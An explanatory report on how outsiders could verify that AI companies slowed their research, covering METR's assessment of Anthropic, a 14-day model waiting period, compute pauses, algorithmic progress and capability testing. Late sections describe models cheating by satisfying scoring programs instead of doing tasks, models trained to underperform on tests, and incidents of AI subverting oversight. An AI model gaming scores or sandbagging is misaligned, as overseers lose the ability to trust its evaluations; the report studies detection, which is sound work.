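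The main public evidence compares how fast Anthropic's models gained points on a combined benchmark score before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different ways of analysing the benchmarks. Infobae adds that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive than it was.

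With errors this large, the test could easily miss a modest slowdown. If Anthropic's acceleration fell from 2 to 1.6, the new figure would still be within the old one's confidence interval. The word "sustained" also makes the test slow, because evaluators need several models to tell a lasting change from a single good or bad model.

METR's estimate is more useful as a check on what Anthropic had said. Anthropic had paused some RL environments during the summer, and Amodei called for slower progress in September, in the middle of METR's assessment. METR still found much faster progress than a year earlier. This is strong evidence that Anthropic hadn't returned to its earlier pace by October, although the pauses may have had some effect, because Anthropic might have been even faster without them. The assessment ended a month before Anthropic announced its waiting period and the larger staff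 transfer, so it doesn't cover the effects of either.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Most of the public has to take these conclusions on trust because, according to the assessment, Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

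Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. A company that had slowed would face the same difficulty, because the evidence that best explains its pace would also help its competitors most.

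### What staff say about their own speed

Employees can report how much faster AI makes them, but METR has criticised Anthropic's use of such reports twice. In its May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was too small and the questions weren't detailed enough. METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed the survey, and had found in its own earlier research that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR judged that the risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of the work itself.

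Outsiders could not repeat the analysis either. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the survey and Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

By the autumn, staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model were reporting in informal polls on the messaging service Slack that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not mean an equal gain for the company.

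A large speedup on some tasks can produce a much smaller speedup overall. Suppose half of a research project's time goes to work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half goes to waiting for training runs and making decisions, which take as long as before. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5 / 12 = 0.54 of the original time, so it is 1.85 times as fast. The employees could therefore be right about their own work even if METR is right that the company's progress had roughly doubled.

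### Measures a company could add

Chan and colleagues think that no single measure tracks research automation perfectly, so companies should combine several. They consider three relatively easy for a company to collect: the number of researchers, the distribution of computing power, and the capital share, which is the share of research spending that goes to equipment such as computers rather than to pay. If a company had 10% fewer researchers while its capital share and the computing power for agents rose, a rival would have reason to think that machines had replaced the missing researchers.

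A record of how researchers spend their time would also help, though it takes more work to collect. It could show whether people who moved to safety teams still worked part of the week on their old projects. Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety research and capabilities research. If the speed-up for capabilities were much larger, a company could move a fifth of its people to safety and its capabilities research could still advance faster than its safety research.

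Other measures concern human control, such as lists of what AI systems may do and counts of incidents in which they subvert oversight. A permission list can show when a model first received access to research code, which helps check a developer's claim that it limited the model's use.

Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the more sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which might publish industry-wide totals. This would protect trade secrets, but a rival could not use the totals to judge any one company. If four companies of equal size reported their research compute and one of them halved it, the total would fall by only 12.5%, and nobody outside the government would know which company was responsible.

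### Limits on internal use

A company can reduce the work its AI models do by restricting their internal use. OpenAI imposed such restrictions for security reasons after the Hugging Face attack. It stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It later opened a narrower, more secure route for running code and assessed each job before letting it resume. In mid-August, a significant number of jobs were still on hold.

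OpenAI said that its stricter security standards had caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. That is plausible, since agents need to run code to do experiments. In 2026, OpenAI also paused internal deployment of a long-horizon model (one that works on long tasks). To estimate how much such a pause slows research, a rival needs to know how much research the model was doing and which model staff used instead.

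The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic has delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. The word "full" leaves open how many staff could already use it. Anthropic might have gotten much of the benefit from a smaller group of users if that group included the people working on the next model.

Limits on internal use of new models matter because, according to The Indian Express, unreleased models were behind the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. Three of those models finished training between July and October 2026.

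### The 14-day waiting period

On 30 November Amodei announced a more specific limit. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Staff may use it for security, alignment and safety work as soon as the company clears it for internal use. According to Mathur, Anthropic describes the rule as an experiment and may lengthen the period.

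Amodei wants a law that requires developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and Freedom Bunker reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, since it would keep models from speeding up their own successors out of control. It would also give people time to study each model. A 14-day wait is too short for much study, but Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on the next generation immediately.

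The effect on research depends on how often new models arrive and how much each one helps. If the wait is no longer than the interval between models, then:

slowdown = (w / T) × (1 − 1 / (1 + g))

w is the waiting period, T is the number of days between new models, and g is the amount by which each model speeds up research compared with the last. The company uses its previous model for w days out of every T, and research is slower by the bracketed amount on those days.

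Suppose a new model arrives every 60 days and makes research 10% faster than the one before. If staff must wait 14 days before using each new model, they are one model behind for 14 of every 60 days. Research is about 9% slower on those days, or about 2% slower overall. With a 60-day wait, staff are always one model behind, and research is about 9% slower. With a 90-day wait, they are one model behind half the time and two models behind the other half, which makes research about 13% slower.

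| Speed-up from each new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 5% | 7% |
| 10% | 2% | 9% | 13% |
| 25% | 5% | 20% | 28% |
| 50% | 8% | 33% | 44% |
| 100% | 12% | 50% | 63% |

METR's estimate gives a rough idea of which row applies. If Anthropic's research doubled in speed over a year through six new models, each model added about 12%, so a 14-day wait would slow research by 2.5%. If staff productivity doubled with a new model, as the staff polls suggest, the last row would apply, and the same wait would slow research by 12%. METR's low opinion of the polls is a reason to prefer the smaller figure.

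A loss of 2% is about eight days a year. At that rate, Anthropic's waiting period would take more than five years to set the company back as much as a six-week delay. The 60-day wait would set it back about 33 days a year, and the 90-day wait about 48. A company doesn't lose the whole wait, because it can still sell the new model and its researchers can keep working with the old one, though Freedom Bunker calls a legal wait of 60 to 90 days a large share of any company's lead.

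The wait may be slowing Anthropic's research by more than 2%, because the company seems to finish new models more often than in this example. The three unreleased models finished training in July, between August and September, and between September and October, or roughly one every 40 days. At that interval, with the same 10% speed-up, a 14-day wait slows research by about 3%. But the rule covers only models that advance the frontier, and some of the three may not have done so.

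The loss is smaller if the company would have waited part of that time anyway. Suppose staff normally need ten days after training to test a model and connect it to their research tools. A 14-day rule then adds four days, and research slows by about 0.6%. To judge the rule's effect, a rival would have to know how long Anthropic used to take between finishing a model's training and first using it in research.

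The waiting period would matter much more if AI came to do most of the research. Suppose each model made research 50% faster and the next one arrived after 20 days. A 14-day wait would slow research by 23%, and a 60-day wait would keep the company three models behind and slow it by 70%. These figures assume a fixed 20-day interval, but the wait would also delay new models, so the actual loss would be larger. The rule is therefore mainly protection against a future acceleration. It doesn't slow research much now, so a company that was still racing could easily accept a 14-day wait.

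### Confirming that a company waited

To confirm a 14-day waiting period, an auditor has to show that nobody used the new model for capabilities research during that time. The auditor first needs to know when training ended. A company could declare a model finished, give it more RL during the 14 days, and then use the improved version immediately. It could also use a partly trained version before the waiting period began, if that version was already better than the previous model. The rule would have to treat both versions as new models.

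Access records are the easiest to check. They can show when the company first allowed its researchers or agents to call the model, and what each job did. OpenAI already has a system that could produce such records. According to Help Net Security, it monitors all use of Astra that involves tools, including the sequence of actions an agent takes. An auditor could search those records for capabilities research, but they would be less useful if a researcher only asked the model for ideas, which requires no tools.

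The exemption for safety work makes the records harder to interpret, because safety research can also improve capabilities. If an alignment researcher used the new model to find out why a training method produces bad behaviour, the capabilities team could apply the finding without using the model.

The larger problem is that a company can copy a model's files to machines the auditor doesn't know about. Hidden machines also weaken a verified disclosure of compute allocation, but a company would have to hide many chips to do much more research than it reported. It could break a waiting period with far fewer, because a few senior researchers could learn a great deal from a new model without using much computing power.

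Random checks don't solve this. If forbidden use of the model took up 0.1% of the compute that a company had reported as non-capabilities work, a sample of 30 projects would have only a 3% chance of including any of it. The 14 days could also fit between two reports in Larsen and Dean's system, so an auditor would have to monitor the company's machines continuously to catch the forbidden use as it happened.

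A company could obey the rule and avoid most of its effect by using a competitor's latest model while it waited to use its own. An inventory of the company's chips would not show this, because the model would run on the competitor's machines. The auditor would also need the company's contracts and its records of outside AI services.

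## Algorithmic progress during a compute pause

How long a pause in large training runs delays a new capability depends on how fast methods improve during the pause and how much of that improvement needs large runs.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency, the A in E = C × A, by comparing how much training compute developers needed to reach the same level of performance at different dates. If one model reached a certain score with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023 and another reached the same score with 10²⁴ FLOP in 2025, efficiency rose ninefold in two years, or threefold a year.

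Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways of doing this. One is to plot the models that reach a chosen score and draw a line through them. Often there are only a handful, so a single odd model can tilt the line, and some lines imply gains of 30,000-fold a year. The other is to fit a statistical model to many AI models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use a relation of this form:

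score = k × ln(F) + b

If better methods raise a model's score by Δb points in a year at the same training compute, training becomes e^(Δb / k) times as efficient, where k is the number of points the score rises for each unit increase in the natural log of compute. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) put k at about 6.5 points on an index that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. If better methods added 7.1 points to that index in a year at the same compute, training would become e^(7.1 / 6.5) ≈ 3 times as efficient.

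The best-known estimate for pretraining, from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, is also a gain of about threefold a year. Amodei guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives about sixfold, from later work by Ho and colleagues. In the Epoch AI article, Ho's best guess is tenfold including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

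### Why the estimates differ

The main problem with these estimates is a shortage of data. Developers often don't publish training compute, and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. The statistical analysis also adds assumptions. Ho had assumed that all companies have equally good methods at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could cut the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. None of the estimates fully covers post-training, where much of the recent progress has been. Across the pretraining studies that Epoch AI collected, the error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

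Some estimates also measure different things. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, warn that methods may improve faster at reproducing existing capabilities than at reaching new ones. A follower can train on text from a stronger model, for example, which the leader cannot do. The highest figures, up to 60-fold a year in *The Closing Window* (2026), are probably best read as rates of catching up. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) similarly finds that technical progress has had its largest effects below the frontier, where compute matters less.

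A rate of 60-fold would therefore greatly overstate a leading company's gains during a pause, though it suggests how quickly others could exploit leaked methods. Three- to sixfold a year is a reasonable working range for the leader. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold.

### Gains that depend on scale

Even a reliable figure for past progress might not apply during a pause, because developers kept making their training runs larger throughout the period it covers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each version needed to perform equally well. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. The changes they tested included the switch from LSTMs, an older design, to Transformers, which today's language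 models use. Together, the changes made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas Ho's 2024 study found a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

The researchers then trained both designs at several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one that took more compute. Their results, extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, imply a total gain of 3,360-fold. Two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale: the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both give larger gains in larger training runs. Most of the apparent progress from new methods may therefore have come from using these two older ones in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

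The experiments were tiny compared with frontier training runs, and Epoch AI objects that the results depend on extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, models improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

If gains do depend on scale, they could also stay hidden during a pause. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example:

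capability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute and A measures the quality of the company's algorithms. Capability is A × T, but raising A above T adds nothing until the company does a larger training run. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000. During a six-month pause A rises to 173, but capability stays the same because T is still 100. If the company then resumes with T at 224, capability jumps to 173 × 224 ≈ 38,800, almost four times its old level. Tests of models trained during the pause would have shown no progress.

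Cunningham and colleagues consider another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. In a long pause, they would have reason to look for methods that work at their current scale.

### Research that can continue

Researchers need hardly any compute to work on theory, collect and clean data, or design tasks for RL. Most progress may come from such work. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that even the success of RL was substantially a data breakthrough, because models first had to become good enough to earn some reward on the tasks.

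Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by training small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. They caution that careful data selection may matter less for large models, and that better designs probably helped mainly by making very large runs possible. A company has to train models to learn which data helps, but small ones may be enough. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that AI systems could do such testing automatically.

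Many other innovations need only small experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the experiments in each original paper used. The 100,000-chip cluster described earlier, which performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, could in principle run most of these experiments in seconds.

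| Innovation | What it does | FLOP | Time on the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.2 seconds |
| Transformer | Basic design of the model | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 1 second |
| RMSNorm | Keeps training stable | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 3 seconds |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central operation | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 16 seconds |
| Median innovation in 2028, if the trend continues | | 10²⁴ | 7 hours |

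Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could test them without training a whole model. Some still needed many chips. ZeRO, which spreads training across machines, briefly used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Barnett calculates that a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. But the compute researchers use per innovation has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level might slow progress.

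His figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything companies keep secret. Suppose a company tries 100 ideas, at 10²⁴ FLOP each, for every one that works. Each successful idea then takes the whole cluster 29 days instead of seven hours. This helps explain how experiments could take about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, a figure Cunningham and colleagues cite, even though individual innovations seem to need so little compute.

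Some research needs training runs nearly as large as those at the frontier. A method that works in a small model can fail in a large one, and Gundlach and colleagues add that the most valuable methods may look unimpressive until researchers scale them up. A complete halt to large runs would stop these tests, but a company that postpones only its largest run can still test methods at a tenth of the size. Both OpenAI and Anthropic continued smaller-scale work during their pauses.

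### Whether labour can replace experiments

If researchers could make up for missing experiments by thinking harder, a company with thousands of AI agents could make rapid progress on few chips. The agents might choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. The opposing view is that any idea eventually needs testing and larger models need larger tests.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to determine whether compute and researchers can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If the companies responded by buying much more compute per researcher, this would suggest that one can replace the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change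 in the ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. The two are substitutes if σ is above 1, and neither can replace the other at all if σ is zero.

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58 in their first model, which measures research compute in FLOP. Their second model instead uses the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute relative to the compute of its frontier models. This model gives an estimate of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although σ cannot be negative in theory.

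Suppose that compute and labour contribute equally at first, and that AI agents then increase a company's research labour tenfold while its compute for experiments stays the same. Its effective research effort rises 4.6-fold if σ is 2.58, but doesn't rise if σ is zero. If the company instead keeps the same staff and halves its compute for experiments, research effort falls by 27% with σ at 2.58 and by 50% with σ at zero.

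The evidence is too weak to choose between them. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The 90% estimate for experiments in the same year implies a ratio of research to training compute closer to nine to one, although the two sources may define research differently. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

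The second model implies that if a company stops increasing the size of its frontier runs while its research compute grows 2.5-fold a year, after a year it can run 2.5 times as many near-frontier experiments. So even if a shortage of such experiments limits research, pausing the large runs eases that shortage. Only a limit on research compute would make it worse.

Companies could produce much better evidence of how much their research depends on compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If a company published the results, a rival could better judge how much a cut in research compute would slow that company.

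### Six months of software overhang

If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, it improves by a factor of r^(m/12) over a pause of m months. A six-month pause therefore builds up a software overhang of √3 ≈ 1.7 if efficiency improves threefold a year, or 2.4 if it improves sixfold. A company that adds no chips during those six months also misses the growth in compute it would otherwise have had, which is a factor of √5 ≈ 2.2 if its compute would have grown fivefold a year.

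Without a pause, the company would have gained from both better algorithms and more compute. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, its effective compute would have grown by a factor of 1.7 × 2.2 ≈ 3.9 in six months. With the pause, it grew by a factor of only 1.7, leaving it short by a factor of 2.2. At its usual pace of fifteenfold a year, the company takes 3.6 months to grow by that much, so the six-month pause delayed it by 3.6 months.

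| Efficiency gain per year | Overhang after six months | Delay | Overhang at half speed | Delay at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.7 | 3.6 months | 1.3 | 4.8 months |
| 6-fold | 2.4 | 2.8 months | 1.6 | 4.4 months |
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 2.5 months | 1.8 | 4.2 months |

Half speed means that each improvement takes twice as long to find, and it is much harder to achieve than it sounds. A company would have to cut its research compute by about 63% to halve its speed, assuming, as earlier for compute caps, that a tenfold change in research compute changes the speed fivefold.

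The last row also roughly describes a company that usually improves threefold a year but whose AI systems have doubled its pace of research, so that it would improve ninefold a year. Faster research shortens the delay caused by a pause in large runs.

The table assumes no new chips arrive. If they do arrive and research continues at full speed, the company loses only the help of the models it skipped. If research runs at half speed while the chips arrive, the delay is 1.2 months at the threefold rate and 1.6 months at the sixfold rate. Lifland therefore argues that pacing is much more effective if companies slow software progress as well as delay training runs.

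All these figures treat methods found during the pause as ready to use. If researchers need large tests to confirm them, the company may spend part of the recovered time running those tests after it resumes. If the gains from these methods grow with scale, the benefit on resumption could be larger than the table shows.

### What each figure would show

A company's largest run would use the same compute whether its methods had improved by a factor of 1.3 or 2.4 during the pause. The run schedule is only slightly more informative, because it shows how long an overhang has had to build up but not how large it is. A rival can use the dates to calculate a range, as in the table, but the company's research might have been much faster or slower.

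R&D compute measures the part of research that depends on experiments. If a company cuts it by two thirds and an auditor confirms this, research has very probably slowed, although the dispute over σ makes it hard to say by how much. An unchanged figure is also weak evidence of a slowdown, because better methods become harder to find and a company that stops increasing its research effort should gradually slow down. According to Cunningham and colleagues, efficiency has grown about threefold a year while companies' staff and experimental compute grew at about the same rate. In a simple version of their model, if research effort stopped growing, efficiency would improve 2.1-fold in the first year and 1.5-fold in the second, instead of threefold in each.

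That slowdown occurs, however, only if the whole research effort stops growing, including the work of AI agents. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running models that write code) had grown a hundredfold in six months. A company could hold its R&D compute constant and give more of it to agents, which might speed up research or might just leave fewer chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to report compute for experiments and inference separately, which would help a rival tell which was happening.

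Staffing figures capture little of the work on data, partly because much of it happens outside the company. Epoch AI notes that one data supplier, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including RL tasks. A staffing report would therefore be more useful if it included spending on data. If a company said it had slowed down but doubled its purchases of RL tasks, a rival would have good reason to doubt it. A fall in spending would be weaker evidence of a slowdown, because the company's own agents could be writing the tasks instead.

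### Reference runs

A company could measure algorithmic progress directly by using its best current methods every few months to train a model to the same fixed score, then reporting how much compute this took. If it needed 10²² FLOP in January and 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP in July, its methods improved by a factor of 1.7 in six months, or threefold a year. If it instead needed 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in July, research was going at about half that speed.

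Such runs would take little compute. Patel and Han's experiment was close to a public version of the idea, and its largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP. The 100,000-chip cluster performs that many operations in a quarter of a second, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take it seven hours. The company could repeat the test at several sizes, and would need to, because a small run can miss methods that help only at scale.

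The measurement has to be precise to be useful over a short pause. Patel and Han found that data and designs together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year (1.49 to 1.65 within one standard deviation). Over six years, that is about a 15-fold gain (11 to 20). If a six-month comparison had the same proportional error, a true 1.7-fold gain could easily appear as 1.3 to 2.3, so the comparison wouldn't reliably distinguish full speed from half speed. A company could reduce the error by training many copies of each model from different random starting points.

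The rules of the test also affect the result. Patel and Han's figure of 1.57 is about half the usual estimate of threefold, partly because their models were small and their benchmarks easy. If the target score is fixed, the training run needed to reach it shrinks as methods improve. At threefold a year, the run would be 27 times smaller after three years and would reveal little about large models. The baseline matters too, since Gundlach and colleagues show that one series of models improves by 63% a year compared with an LSTM but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer. A company should therefore fix the score, the model sizes and the baseline before the pause begins. It would also need rules for distillation and some way to include RL.

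A reference run reveals how good a company's methods are without revealing what they are. Even that is sensitive, because a company may not want competitors to know where it stands. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need for a given capability. A company could instead publish an index, which would show its rate of progress but not its level. Competitors could still infer from a sudden improvement that it had found something important, which might encourage them to look for it or try to steal it.

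The more serious weakness is that a company can leave out its best methods. It could train the reference model with last year's recipe and report that nothing had changed, and the result would look the same as if progress had really been slow. An auditor could check that the recipe matched the one behind the company's latest model, but this would miss the overhang, which consists of methods the company hasn't yet used in a large model. The company could plausibly claim that those methods weren't ready. The auditor would have to look through recent experiments for methods that worked and ask why the reference run didn't include them.

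A company that hides its progress during the pause risks exposure when it resumes large runs, because an auditor can then compare the new model's recipe with that of the last reference run. If the new recipe is three times as efficient and the experiments behind it date from the pause, the company concealed its progress. This risk may deter a company that expects to make more such disclosures, but a rival would learn of the deception only after it had lost time.

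Suppose a company that had slowed its research would report a slow reference run with probability 0.7. A company that was still racing might report one with probability 0.4 if it could choose the recipe itself. The likelihood ratio is 1.75, so a slow run would raise the estimated probability that research has slowed from 25% to 37%. If auditors can search the company's experiments for missing methods, the probability that a racing company reports a slow run might fall to 0.1. The ratio is then 7 and the estimate rises to 70%, just above the two-thirds that the developer in the earlier example needed.

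### Restricting the research itself

Governments could try to stop the research instead of measuring it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes this on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above a threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors those above 10²² FLOP. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

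Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI proposal, had shown that about half of the innovations in his catalogue would have been possible with eight H100s. Because the limits on chips would leave a lot of research possible, the agreement would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues compare this ban to restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research. They want to keep it as narrow as possible and exempt uses such as self-driving cars.

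Governments would enforce the ban by gathering intelligence, interviewing researchers and running whistleblower programmes. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

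One objection to such a ban, as to a cap on capabilities R&D, is that some research serves more than one purpose. A narrow ban would miss much of this research, and a broad one would stop a lot of useful work. Barnett accepts that such restrictions delay the benefits of AI along with the risks. Governments would also have to question scientists about their ideas, which many people would consider an unacceptable intrusion even if the danger were real.

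Enforcement would become harder over time. Interviews and whistleblowing work when people do the research, but a small group using capable AI agents would have few people to question or come forward. *The Closing Window* warns that as methods improve, governments would have to keep lowering the compute thresholds, and that compute-based control would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model. A successful ban on research would delay this, but any research that escaped the ban would make the remaining limits easier to evade. Scher and colleagues concede that advances in AI would make their plan less effective, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

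The check on approved methods could be useful even without a treaty. A company that announces a pause could give an auditor its current training recipe and promise to use only that recipe for its first large training run after the pause. The auditor could then compare it with the recipe used in that run, without publishing either. This would keep methods developed during the pause out of that run, though the company could still save them for the next one.

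## Capability test results

An auditor needs far less access to test a finished model than to compare two training recipes, which a company guards most closely. Anyone who can use the model can test it on the same problems as its predecessor and compare the scores.

### Why a score includes better methods

Unlike the inputs discussed so far, a test score reflects everything that went into a model: compute, data, methods, and the work of people and AI agents. If researchers find a better method and the company uses it to train a model of the same size, the score rises even though training compute stays flat.

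Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. The earlier estimate of 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute roughly accounts for this rise. Fivefold annual growth in training compute adds 6.5 × ln 5 ≈ 10.5 points a year, and a threefold annual improvement in methods adds 6.5 × ln 3 ≈ 7.1. If a company stopped increasing its training compute but kept improving its methods at the same rate, its score would still rise by about seven points a year.

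An observer should look for a slower rise in test results, not a flat line. Amodei warned in September that under pacing "progress will still seem fast".

A capability test score reflects only the methods a company has already put into a model. If the company pauses large training runs while its methods keep improving, the resulting software overhang won't affect its scores until it trains its next large model. Reference runs could show some of that overhang earlier.

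### Models that outsiders cannot test

Most published scores describe released models, and a company's best internal model may be months ahead. In October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had no complete internal system significantly more advanced than its public ones, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. That was no longer true a year later. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that OpenAI's November 2026 figures include an internal model clearly ahead of GPT-6.2. METR had also found unreleased models at Anthropic.

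If scores rise by 15 ECI points a year, an internal model that is six months ahead of the public one scores about 7.5 points higher. A constant gap would have little effect on an estimate of pace, because the public scores would rise at the same rate as the internal ones, only later. A changing gap would distort the estimate. If a company that used to release models two months after training starts waiting four months, its public scores fall 2.5 points behind their old trend even though its research has not slowed. A company that really has slowed can hide it for a while by testing less and releasing sooner.

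A company also chooses which models to release. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders lost the chance to test it. A company could even sell only smaller models and keep its strongest one for research. Its public scores would then show almost nothing about how fast it was progressing.

A model usually scores higher with more time, more attempts, better tools and instructions that suit it, so a company that wants to look slow can also lower the score by withholding these. A cruder method is to train the model to underperform. The AI Futures Project suggests two ways to detect such training. Auditors could train the model further on the tested tasks, which should bring out any hidden ability, and they could have AI systems search the company's research records for training meant to lower scores. The group would also include private benchmarks, since a company can't prepare a model for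 problems it has never seen.

### How scoring rules and test software change the result

Even honest testers can get very different results from the same model. In June 2026, METR published three values for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The value depends on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task properly. Counting all these attempts as failures gives the lowest value, and counting them all as successes gives the highest.

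The highest of the three time horizon values is 24 times the lowest. If a company's time horizon doubled every four months, it would take more than 18 months to grow that much, so the choice of scoring rule matters far more than any slowdown announced so far. METR also regards values above 16 hours as unreliable because its current tasks include too few long ones, so only the lowest value is within the range the test can measure.

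Cheating also affects comparisons over time. Suppose a company trains its next model to cheat less, and the model honestly completes some tasks on which its predecessor cheated. Its time horizon rises under the strict rule, which counts cheating as failure, although it may be no more capable. Its horizon can fall under the lenient rule, which counts cheating as success, because some tasks that the old model passed by cheating are too hard to pass honestly. To compare the two models, a rival would need the results for both under both rules.

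A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that presents the tasks, passes on the model's actions and manages what it remembers. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the model has to work out for itself, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness of ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used memory features designed by OpenAI. Both results came out on the same day in September 2026.

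Both scores are correct. The standard harness is the fairer basis for comparing companies, while the 99.9% score is closer to what OpenAI's own researchers can get out of the model. But a company that reported 99.9% for one model and then switched to the standard harness for the next could appear to have gone backwards. Once a model scores 99.9%, the test also can't measure further progress on that harness. Evaluators who want to follow a trend have to replace their tests every year or so, and scores on the new test can't be compared directly with the old ones.

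### How long a slowdown takes to show

Suppose none of these problems arises and an observer simply follows a rival's ECI scores. If the scores normally rise by 15 points a year, a six-week delay leaves the rival's score about 1.7 points lower than it would otherwise have been, or 0.6 points lower if the company recovers two thirds of the lost time. Halving the rate of progress for six months leaves the score 3.75 points lower.

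Those are small amounts for this index. Epoch AI recalculates the scores as it adds models and benchmarks, and a model's score can move by up to a point even though the model hasn't changed. New models also arrive at irregular intervals. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, while the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The top score therefore showed no progress for about a year while several companies were racing to catch up with GPT-4.

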